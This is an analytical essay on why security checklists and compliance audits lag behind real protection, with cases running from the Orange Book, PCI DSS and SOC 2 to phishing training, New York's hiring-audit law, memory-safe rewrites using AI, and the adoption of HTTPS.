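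Some substitution of a checklist for security itself is unavoidable. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that calling a system secure requires some criteria to measure it against. A shared list also helps buyers, who otherwise can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one. But a company can have every item on the list and still be easy to attack, because an item may do little good, like the password expiry that some auditors still demand, or the attacker may use a weakness that isn't on the list.

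Checklists have worked well in other fields. Matt Honea, head of security at Hippocratic AI, gives a medical example in SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*. In a 2009 study, a 19-item surgical checklist sharply reduced complications and deaths at eight hospitals. The researchers could count deaths before and after the hospitals started using it. Security teams rarely have a comparable count, so a useless item can stay on their lists for years.

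### The Orange Book

Stewart Baker's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a history written for Microsoft, starts with the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, on which military and intelligence agencies needed to keep classified data from other users. Many experts thought the solution was to set security standards and test systems against them. Sixty years later, Baker considers this the closest thing anyone has to a solution, but "at best a partial success".

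Much of the detail comes from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Steven Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led secure software development at Microsoft. In the 1970s the US military paid for research on secure systems of its own. Late in the decade it decided instead to grade the products that computer companies were already selling. It published its criteria in August 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book after the colour of their cover.

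The Orange Book's grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also attaches a classification to each file and a clearance to each user, and uses them to enforce mandatory controls, which stop secret information from reaching uncleared users even if the file's owner would allow it. A1 added a formally verified design. The Orange Book's developers nicknamed B1 "training wheels" and expected companies to start at C2 and climb, because they assumed that customers would want mandatory controls.

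Companies soon found the evaluations harder than they had expected. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF product as a likely C2, but in 1984 evaluators gave it a C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. The wording also caused disputes. The people who wrote the criteria had worked in the same field for years and knew what they meant by phrases such as "named objects", but other people applied the criteria. Evaluators and companies argued over whether the channels that programs use to communicate with each other counted as objects. In 1988 a contributor to their online forum defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant.

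Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little at those grades. Companies hired people to write the documents, which, according to Lipner, satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers who built the products.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Navy experiment with military email, a system built on them proved almost unusable. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year because too few people would buy it. The government had already lowered its aim to C2, a weaker rating, in a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

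The policy did produce more evaluations, though many came after the deadline. Lipner's figures show 76 completed between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, with 28 finished in 1994 and 1995. A grade could also apply to a machine that few people would use. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that Microsoft's Windows NT earned its C2 only for a computer with no network connection and no removable disks.

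### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

European countries had set up their own schemes, so a company selling in both markets had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 the governments replaced both with an international standard, the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. The new standard removed the duplication but kept the extensive paperwork and arguments over interpretation.

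Evaluations also remained slow. Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, reported that many products were near the end of their useful lives, or already obsolete, by the time they passed. Companies often could not say exactly what a product was supposed to protect until late in its development, so the evaluation started late too. Approval showed that the product performed the security functions its maker had listed, not that it could resist an attack. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Audrey Dale, the director of the American scheme, acknowledged the companies' frustration and said her staff were working on it.

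By the late 1990s, independent researchers had begun to look for vulnerabilities in commercial products and publish them. According to Lipner, their work made it evident that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Some national schemes were questioning the evaluation process by 2005. In 2014 the American scheme stopped evaluating whole operating systems, which had been the main purpose of the Orange Book, because the benefit did not justify the cost. It kept narrower tests of specific features. This change came about 15 years after the researchers' evidence began to appear.

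Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a security company, defended the scheme as flawed but better than any other that anyone had tried. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports Smith's view that evaluation schemes lead to more secure products. That can be true even if certified products are no harder to break into, because an evaluation may lead a company to fix several faults and still leave the one that an attacker needs. Lipner also notes that most large companies added the features C2 called for, and that these are now common, but he leaves open whether the companies would have added them anyway.

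The schemes lasted partly because governments both wrote the standards and bought the products. According to O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria*, standards with this kind of support become important quickly and stay in force for a long time. A company that thought an evaluation was pointless still needed it to sell to government. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports Baker's idea that early design choices reflect the period in which they were made and are hard to undo. The Orange Book's mandatory controls, for example, came from the Air Force's wish to let people with different clearances share a mainframe. They had little to do with the networked office computers that most evaluated software ran on.

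### Passing the card industry's assessment

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. These break down into hundreds of smaller items. Large merchants must pass a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor they choose and pay. Most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Target passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013, about two months before hackers stole 40 million card numbers from its checkout terminals. The hackers got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

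Defenders of the standard reply that a company can pass an assessment and then let its controls lapse. Visa took this position in 2009, after a breach at Heartland, a card processor that had also passed. Visa said no breached company had yet turned out to be compliant at the time of the breach.

Visa's statement may well be true, but it is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches. Suppose a company has to keep 250 items in order, and each item independently has a 99 per cent chance of being in order on any given day. The chance that all of them are in order is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. An investigator would therefore find at least one lapse at about 92 per cent of such companies, whether or not anyone had broken in. To show that compliance helps, someone would have to compare breach rates at similar companies with and without lapses, but Visa's statement covered only companies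 that had been breached.

Some items on the list almost certainly help. For example, a thief who copies properly encrypted card numbers can't use them without the key. That is a reason to use encryption, but it doesn't show that certified companies are safer than uncertified ones. Visa's reply also makes the standard harder to improve, because if every breach counts as a lapse by the company, no breach can count as evidence that an item is useless or that an important one is missing.

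### SOC 2 and the companies that pay for it

A similar system covers suppliers that hold other companies' data, such as online software firms. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, using criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and lists any exceptions it found. An AICPA vice-president explained in a Journal of Accountancy podcast why the report is not a certification, although suppliers often advertise it as one.

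Honea thinks SOC 2 succeeded because everyone agreed on what the report should look like, so a supplier could answer a thousand customers with one document. Because of this network effect, a supplier that prepared a more revealing report in its own format would still have to produce a SOC 2 report for the many customers who ask for one. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, describes billboards warning start-ups that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. Scytale, the company behind the billboards, sells help with getting one.

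The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and it wants a clean report quickly. An auditor who is slow or finds many faults risks losing the work to another firm. Some software companies now collect the evidence for suppliers and also refer them to auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that auditors were signing many reports within days or weeks. It added that an auditor's independence could be questioned if the referring company had promised the supplier a favourable result.

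The buyer could correct for this by reading the report closely, but its purchasing department may only need to record that the report exists. According to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, almost nobody reads the whole report, which can be 80 pages long, and few readers could judge whether the controls in it work.

The report also protects managers. If a supplier has a breach, the manager who chose it can point out that it had passed an audit. The law sometimes gives companies a similar defence. Since 2018, Ohio law has let a company defend itself against some data-breach lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. That gives companies a reason to follow the framework even where they doubt it, and to be wary of replacing it with something better but less familiar.

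A scandal in 2026 showed how little buyers may notice. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through audits in days. In January 2026 its co-founder Selin Kocalar said it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March an anonymous critic, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using audit firms that approved whatever they received. The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' draft reports. ComplianceHub's summary of the accusations described the 493 or 494 leaked SOC 2 reports as essentially identical.

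Delve denied the accusations and said it provided standard templates. Templates could explain why reports on different companies share most of their wording, but they wouldn't explain invented test results. The start-up investor Y Combinator had cut ties with Delve by April. Another client, LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models, dropped Delve after malware got into LiteLLM's open-source product. Its chief executive announced in Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat its certifications with independent auditors.

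If the accusations are true, the reports passed between suppliers, auditors and buyers, and nobody raised a public alarm until an outsider saw hundreds of them together. The customers may also have less protection than they thought, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable.

The AICPA responded by tightening supervision. Accounting firms review one another's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA gave reviewers new guidance on the risks of SOC 2 audits. CertPro, which sells compliance services, reported that the AICPA would also expand its oversight of those reviews from June. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria in late October. None of these changes stops the supplier from choosing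 and paying its auditor.

The same approach is now spreading to AI. Ten days before the consultation opened, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had launched a certification for AI systems and agents. Separately, some AI developers have let outside assessors into their offices. Honea thinks AI is particularly difficult to audit because a statement about how a model behaves goes out of date as soon as the company changes the model or its instructions. He also describes customers sending AI suppliers questionnaires with 300 questions. Because many of the questions he describes call for an essay, a supplier with a good writer can give much the same answers as one with good security.

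### Phishing training that hardly works

Many security checklists include a course that teaches employees to recognise phishing emails. Some employers also send fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Unlike most checklist items, this training is easy to test, because the employer can send another fake email and count how many employees click.

Researchers tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, and presented the results in 2025. They randomly assigned about 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. SC Media UK's *Research* reported that 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least one malicious link during the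 trial, and one person fell for all ten emails.

A difference of 1.7 percentage points gives an employer little protection, because an attacker may need only one employee to click. If 100 of 1,000 employees would click on a phishing email without training, 83 would still click with it.

The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* also reports no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course and how likely they were to fall for a phishing email. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because it measures whether the course's effect wears off rather than what would happen if nobody had ever taken it.

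Part of the explanation may be that people hardly looked at the lessons. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that employees spent a minute or less on the page that appeared after they clicked in 75 per cent of cases, and that a third of users closed it immediately. A lesson that held their attention might do better. The trial covered one organisation and measured only clicks, so it could have missed other benefits of training, such as staff reporting suspicious emails more quickly. The researchers limited their conclusion to training "as commonly deployed today".

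Employers keep the training partly because they have to. American health privacy rules require hospitals to run a security awareness programme for all staff, and PCI DSS requires training when people join and at least once a year thereafter. An auditor can check this in minutes from a list of who completed the course. A hospital that cancelled the course and spent the money on better email filters might be safer, but it would fail the audit. As with password expiry, a manager who drops the course also risks being blamed for the next attack.

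### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that ranks or screens job applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer that uses such a tool must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

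The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which gives the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. American employment practice treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

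The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who collected 44 published reports covering 116 audits, note that even some of the auditors have argued that these audits are not full evaluations of hiring tools.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the software's score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that the score doesn't count for more than the other factors, and then it doesn't have to publish anything. People outside the company can't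 see how much weight the recruiters gave the score.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since they may not have used such software or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The study calls this "null compliance", because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

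Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 might help an applicant sue, and not publishing carried little risk as long as the city rarely checked.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025),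 says the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Relying on complaints didn't solve this, because applicants can't report software they don't know about.

The city agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better inspections could catch employers who clearly use covered software and publish nothing. They would help less with employers who say a recruiter made the final decision, unless the city can see how recruiters used the scores.

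Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to give notice when they use it in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer therefore can't protect itself just by publishing an audit. But a rejected applicant still has to learn that the employer used AI and then show that this use was discriminatory.

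## Programming languages that allow memory errors

Security checklists usually require companies to install software patches promptly. Many patches fix *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Most operating systems and web browsers are written in C and C++, which allow these errors, although other languages prevent nearly all of them.

Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes of memory for a user name, one for each character. The next four bytes hold a number, which is 0 for ordinary users and anything else for administrators. Someone types the twelve characters MARGARET0001. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the first eight characters fill the space for the name and the last four overwrite the number. The number is no longer 0, so the program now treats Margaret as an administrator. Sometimes the neighbouring memory determines which instruction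 the program runs next, and then an attacker can make it run instructions of their own. In a related error, *use after free*, a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps using it after it holds other data.

Python and Java check the length of every such write and stop the program if it is too long. They also automatically detect when a piece of memory is free, which takes time and makes them a poor fit for operating systems. Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, does most of that work before the program runs. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after giving it up.

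C programmers rely instead on care, testing, and patching whatever they missed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a conscientious team that worked this way and still had memory errors to fix. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. The team ran a memory-error detector on every change and tested Bun with random inputs around the clock (fuzzing). Sumner's "small sample" of the bugs fixed in a single release has 13 entries, nearly all of them memory errors or leaks.

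### Fifty-four years of warnings

In 1972 the consultant James P. Anderson explained in a report for the US Air Force that if a program did not check where it was copying data, a user could overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that exploited this kind of error. One of the ways it spread between computers was by sending 536 characters to a program that had reserved space for 512. By a rough but often repeated estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

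Microsoft said in 2019 that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year, and Google gave a similar figure in 2020 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Both figures are dated, but they show how little careful programming and testing had achieved in the three decades since the worm.

A control is known-inadequate only if something better is available, so counting from 1972, which gives 54 years, overstates the lag. Programmers of business software and websites have had safe languages since the 1990s at the latest, and most of them switched. For operating systems, browsers and network equipment, where speed matters more, it is hard to argue that there was a practical safe language much before Rust. Counting from Rust, the lag is about 11 years so far.

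### Why the old code stayed

The world depends on billions of lines of C and C++, and most of them work. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make", and used the browser company Netscape as his example. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes him to show what programmers believed until recently. They had good reason to believe it, because old code contains fixes for problems that nobody remembers, and a team that starts again is likely to rediscover those problems and make new mistakes as well. The staff also have to learn a new language.

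Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime. At that rate, a billion lines would take about 5,600 engineer-years. Software licences also usually disclaim responsibility for damage, so the company that would pay for the rewrite doesn't pay for most of the damage the flaws cause.

### Rewriting nothing

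Google's Android team reduced memory errors without the expense of rewriting most of its old code. From about 2019, it moved new code to memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2022, 24 per cent in 2024 and under 20 per cent in 2025.

Memory flaws fell as a share of Android's flaws partly because other flaws became more common. Android had 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Together with the percentages, those counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 160. But the number of memory flaws still fell by 62 per cent, while most of the old C and C++ remained in use.

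Google's explanation is that old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. In 2024 it estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If the decline is steady, half the remaining flaws disappear every 1.7 to 2.8 years.

Take a half-life of two years and an operating system with 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws. About 293 of them disappear each year. If programmers add 293 more by writing new C++, the total stays at 1,000. The code from the past four years then contains 750 of the flaws, and all the older code, however many million lines it has, contains only 250. The company now has two options:

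- It can write all new code in a safe language. The total falls to 500 after two years, 250 after four and 125 after six, and nobody has rewritten a line.
- It can rewrite everything more than four years old and keep using C++ for new code. The total drops to 750 at once and then climbs back towards 1,000.

The same half-life would have cut Android's memory flaws from 223 in 2019 to 79 in 2022, close to the actual 85. The match is partly luck, since Android's programmers were still writing a good deal of C and C++ in those years, and the count also depends on how hard people looked for flaws. But the reasoning holds over a wide range of half-lives, and it implies that keeping old C code was often sensible, while continuing to write new code in C when a safe language would do was much harder to defend.

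AI has complicated the argument about old code. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source libraries, the shared components that other programs use. Some were in projects that had been through years of fuzzing and, according to Anthropic, had gone unnoticed for decades. If flaws have a two-year half-life, each has about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting 20 years, so a large body of code should still contain a few. But this calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice the easy ones are found first, and the rest may stay hidden only until a defender or an attacker searches with a better method.

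### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026 Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He and the model spent about three hours working out how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and then he had it analyse how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

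None of the code worked at first. Further rounds fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner says the team finds the new code familiar because it follows the original closely, which removes much of the need for retraining.

Sumner has a conflict of interest, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. But Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found convincing signs of that version in his own copy.

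GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was larger, at more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex puts the cost at around $120,000 plus roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub also did not have to stop other work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes 128 separate changes over about 14.5 weeks, with new releases throughout. The old code was in TypeScript, which already prevents memory errors, so this case is evidence about the cost of rewriting but not about memory safety.

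At the per-line price of Bun's translation, translating a billion lines would cost about $310 million. Large technology companies could easily afford that, and it is far less than 5,600 engineer-years would cost. So for code like Bun's, most of the old cost of switching languages has gone.

It is less clear how much other code is like Bun's. Bun had more than a million automatic checks, which were written in TypeScript and so worked unchanged on the Rust version. Many old systems have few tests, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Even with Bun's tests, the Rust version had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line of Zig that checked a result and also did necessary work. Rust omits the equivalent check from release builds, so the work was omitted too.

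The new Bun can still have memory errors. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its guarantees inside marked blocks, which hold about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code. Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

The rewrite also added just over a million lines to review. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on the tests and the AI reviewers. The owner of a JavaScript tool can accept that, but an aircraft manufacturer can't. Aviation regulators expect documents and tests that connect each requirement to the code, and the manufacturer would have to produce most of that evidence again after a rewrite.

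The code's owner also has to want the new version. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* presents a replacement for the C code underlying the programming language OCaml. The replacement passes the OCaml project's own compiler tests, but it is a separate copy, so OCaml's users benefit only if they switch to it or the project adopts it.

### Proving that old code is safe

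A company might not need to rewrite its C code if it could prove that the code has no memory errors. Testing can't prove this, because even a program that takes eight characters of input has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel finished in 2009, whose verification took about 20 person-years.

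In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs and watch for crashes, and turned them into claims that no input would cause a crash. Claude wrote the proofs of these claims, and a separate program checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

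The new proofs are somewhat weaker than the comparison with seL4 suggests. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while these proofs show only that 239 test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor, which is much rarer than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. The restriction to RISC-V may be short-lived. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program, published eight days after Anthropic's.

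A harder limit is that a proof establishes only the statement somebody wrote down. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a project on cryptography, most of the human labour went into getting the statements right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also find that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. Their company sells verification and benefits if specification stays difficult, but the point is sound. This limit matters less for memory errors than for most things, because "this program never touches memory it shouldn't" means much the same for every program, whereas someone has to work out afresh what makes a payment system correct.

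### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Claude had to patch some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them. Those proofs apply to the patched code, so other people's software becomes safer only when the maintainers accept the patches. Many open-source projects depend on a few people or on volunteers, and AI has created far more work for them than they can handle.

Since spring 2026 Anthropic has used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws of all kinds, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. In an early review, the security company VulnCheck reported 23,019 possible flaws and said Anthropic had yet to work through more than 21,000 of them. Many of these may not be real. When VulnCheck checked the ledger again after five months, the published data still covered only a small fraction of the findings,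 and the figures didn't agree with one another.

Repairs are delayed partly because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and check that the repair breaks nothing else. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Claude Mythos's severity ratings are an unreliable guide to what to fix first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a sample of 27 flaws in which 14 had the wrong severity rating, nearly always too high.

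Companies with paid security staff are coping better. Anthropic's May update said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The shortage is worst among volunteers, whose code many of these companies use.

AI can write patches as well as reports, but a maintainer who accepts a patch is responsible for it, so making patches easier to produce doesn't shorten the queue much unless maintainers trust them. For memory errors, the volume of reports strengthens the case for rewriting the code. A project that keeps its C code has to review a separate repair for every reported flaw, and new reports show no sign of stopping. Moving a component to Rust takes one very large review and then prevents most memory errors, including those nobody has found yet,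 but few volunteer projects have anyone free to do that review.

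## Web encryption, an insecure default that was replaced

The owner of an old C program has to find someone to rewrite it and someone to review the result. Website owners once faced a smaller version of this problem. To encrypt a site, they had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. During the 2010s a non-profit organisation and a few large companies took over most of that work. After fifteen years of little change, nearly all web browsing was encrypted by about 2020.

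### What an unencrypted connection exposes

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages and anything the user types as readable text. The data travels over the local Wi-Fi, the user's internet provider and usually several other networks, and anyone who controls one of these networks can read or alter it. The owner of a café's network can see which medical article a customer is reading, and an attacker on that network can add malicious software to a download.

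HTTPS sends the same messages as HTTP, but through an encrypted channel. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) lists three protections: outsiders can't read the messages, they can't change them, and the browser can check that it has reached the right site. An observer may still learn the site's name and roughly how much data passes.

A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain. Without one, an attacker between a customer and a bank could send the browser the attacker's own public key, decrypt everything the customer sends, and pass it on to the bank. The site's owner gets the certificate from a *certificate authority*, which first checks that the owner controls the domain, for example by asking the owner to put a random code on the site. Each browser has a list of authorities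 it trusts and warns the user if an HTTPS site has no valid certificate from one of them. A certificate doesn't show that the owner is honest, since a phishing site can get one for its own domain.

### Fifteen years of little change

Netscape's browser supported HTTPS by 1995. Banks and shops used it for payments, and other sites often encrypted only the page where users typed their passwords. Fifteen years later, most of the web still used HTTP.

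Some of the reasons for leaving web traffic unencrypted were good. Encryption put a noticeable load on 1990s servers, and a weather forecast isn't secret. Schools on slow satellite links could keep one local copy of a popular page for everyone, which encryption prevents. But encryption also protects against tampering. Without it, an attacker can insert malicious code into a weather forecast as easily as into any other page.

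Aertsen (2016, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*) blames the delay on technical complexity and poor economic incentives. The site paid for the certificate and the staff time, while its visitors suffered most of the harm from eavesdropping. The security researcher Scott Helme said that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra, and he thought advertising was one of the biggest obstacles. Browsers warn about or block unencrypted material on an encrypted page, so a news site couldn't easily switch until the companies supplying its ads had switched.

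### From stolen accounts to browser warnings

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. It exploited sites that encrypted only the login page. After a user logs in, a site gives the browser a *session cookie*, a string of characters the browser sends with every later request so the user stays logged in. If those requests are unencrypted, anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network can copy the cookie and use the account without knowing the password. Specialists had known this for years, but Firesheep listed the accounts of people nearby and let its user open one with a double click. Facebook offered encryption for the whole site three months later and made it the default in 2013.

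That June, newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In October, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Felt and colleagues write that publicity about surveillance and tampering led to industry-wide efforts to promote HTTPS, and many large sites switched.

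The next steps made encryption cheaper and put pressure on sites that lacked it:

- In 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. Cloudflare (2026), which delivers web pages on behalf of many site owners, dates its own free certificates to the same year.
- In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority with backing from Mozilla and others, opened to the public. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server can request, install and renew them without anyone's help. By January 2017 it had more than 20 million active certificates.
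- In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In July 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure".

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Chrome using HTTPS rose from between 30 and 45 per cent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 per cent by around 2020. Gerlitz and colleagues give a slower rise, from about 32 per cent in 2015 to nearly 80 per cent in 2022, but the first figure counts pages that Firefox users visited and the second counts servers. Encrypted pages made up most desktop browsing by early 2017. If the lag is counted from 1995, it lasted about 22 years, and most of the change came in the last few.

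### Cost, browser makers and users who noticed nothing

Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites. Felt and colleagues tested about a million websites and found that the share supporting HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 per cent between April 2016 and February 2017. They credit Let's Encrypt and website-building services such as Squarespace, which began to include encryption.

But most browsing happens on large sites, which could always afford a certificate. In February 2017 only 10 per cent of those million sites used HTTPS by default, yet 63 per cent of American page visits in Chrome on Windows were encrypted. Let's Encrypt also can't have started the growth, because Chrome's figures were already rising in 2014, before anyone could get a certificate from it.

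Browser warnings came even later, so they can't have started the growth either. They may well have contributed to its later stages, but free certificates were spreading in the same years, and no group of sites was exempt from the warnings for comparison. Browser makers also applied pressure by limiting some new features to encrypted sites, including one that lets a site work offline. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to these features and to public demand. They judged this rather than measured it, and most of them worked for Google or Mozilla, which were promoting HTTPS.

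Google described the search bonus as "a very lightweight signal", but the bonus may still have reassured site owners who feared that switching would hurt their ranking. Justia reports that the technology site CNET said in a talk at a 2017 Google conference that it had worried about speed, search ranking and advertising prices, and that all three improved after the switch. Google was unlikely to feature a company that regretted switching.

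Users didn't have to learn anything, because they could type the same address as before and the site would redirect them to the encrypted version. Browsers had supported HTTPS for years, so a site that switched could protect its visitors immediately without losing them, whereas a signed RPKI record has no effect until other networks filter routes. This helps explain why the change could be so fast, but not why it happened when it did, since most of this had been true since the 1990s. The public scandals and the falling cost fit the timing better, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

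### Who stayed behind

In 2017, only 36 per cent of Japanese and 29 per cent of South Korean page visits in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Felt and colleagues could not explain these low rates. South Korea's 100 most popular sites supported HTTPS about as often as Spain's did, so the few sites that South Koreans visited most may have lacked it. Worldwide, less popular sites were also less likely to support HTTPS. It was available on 87 per cent of the top 100 sites but only 51 per cent of the top 100,000.

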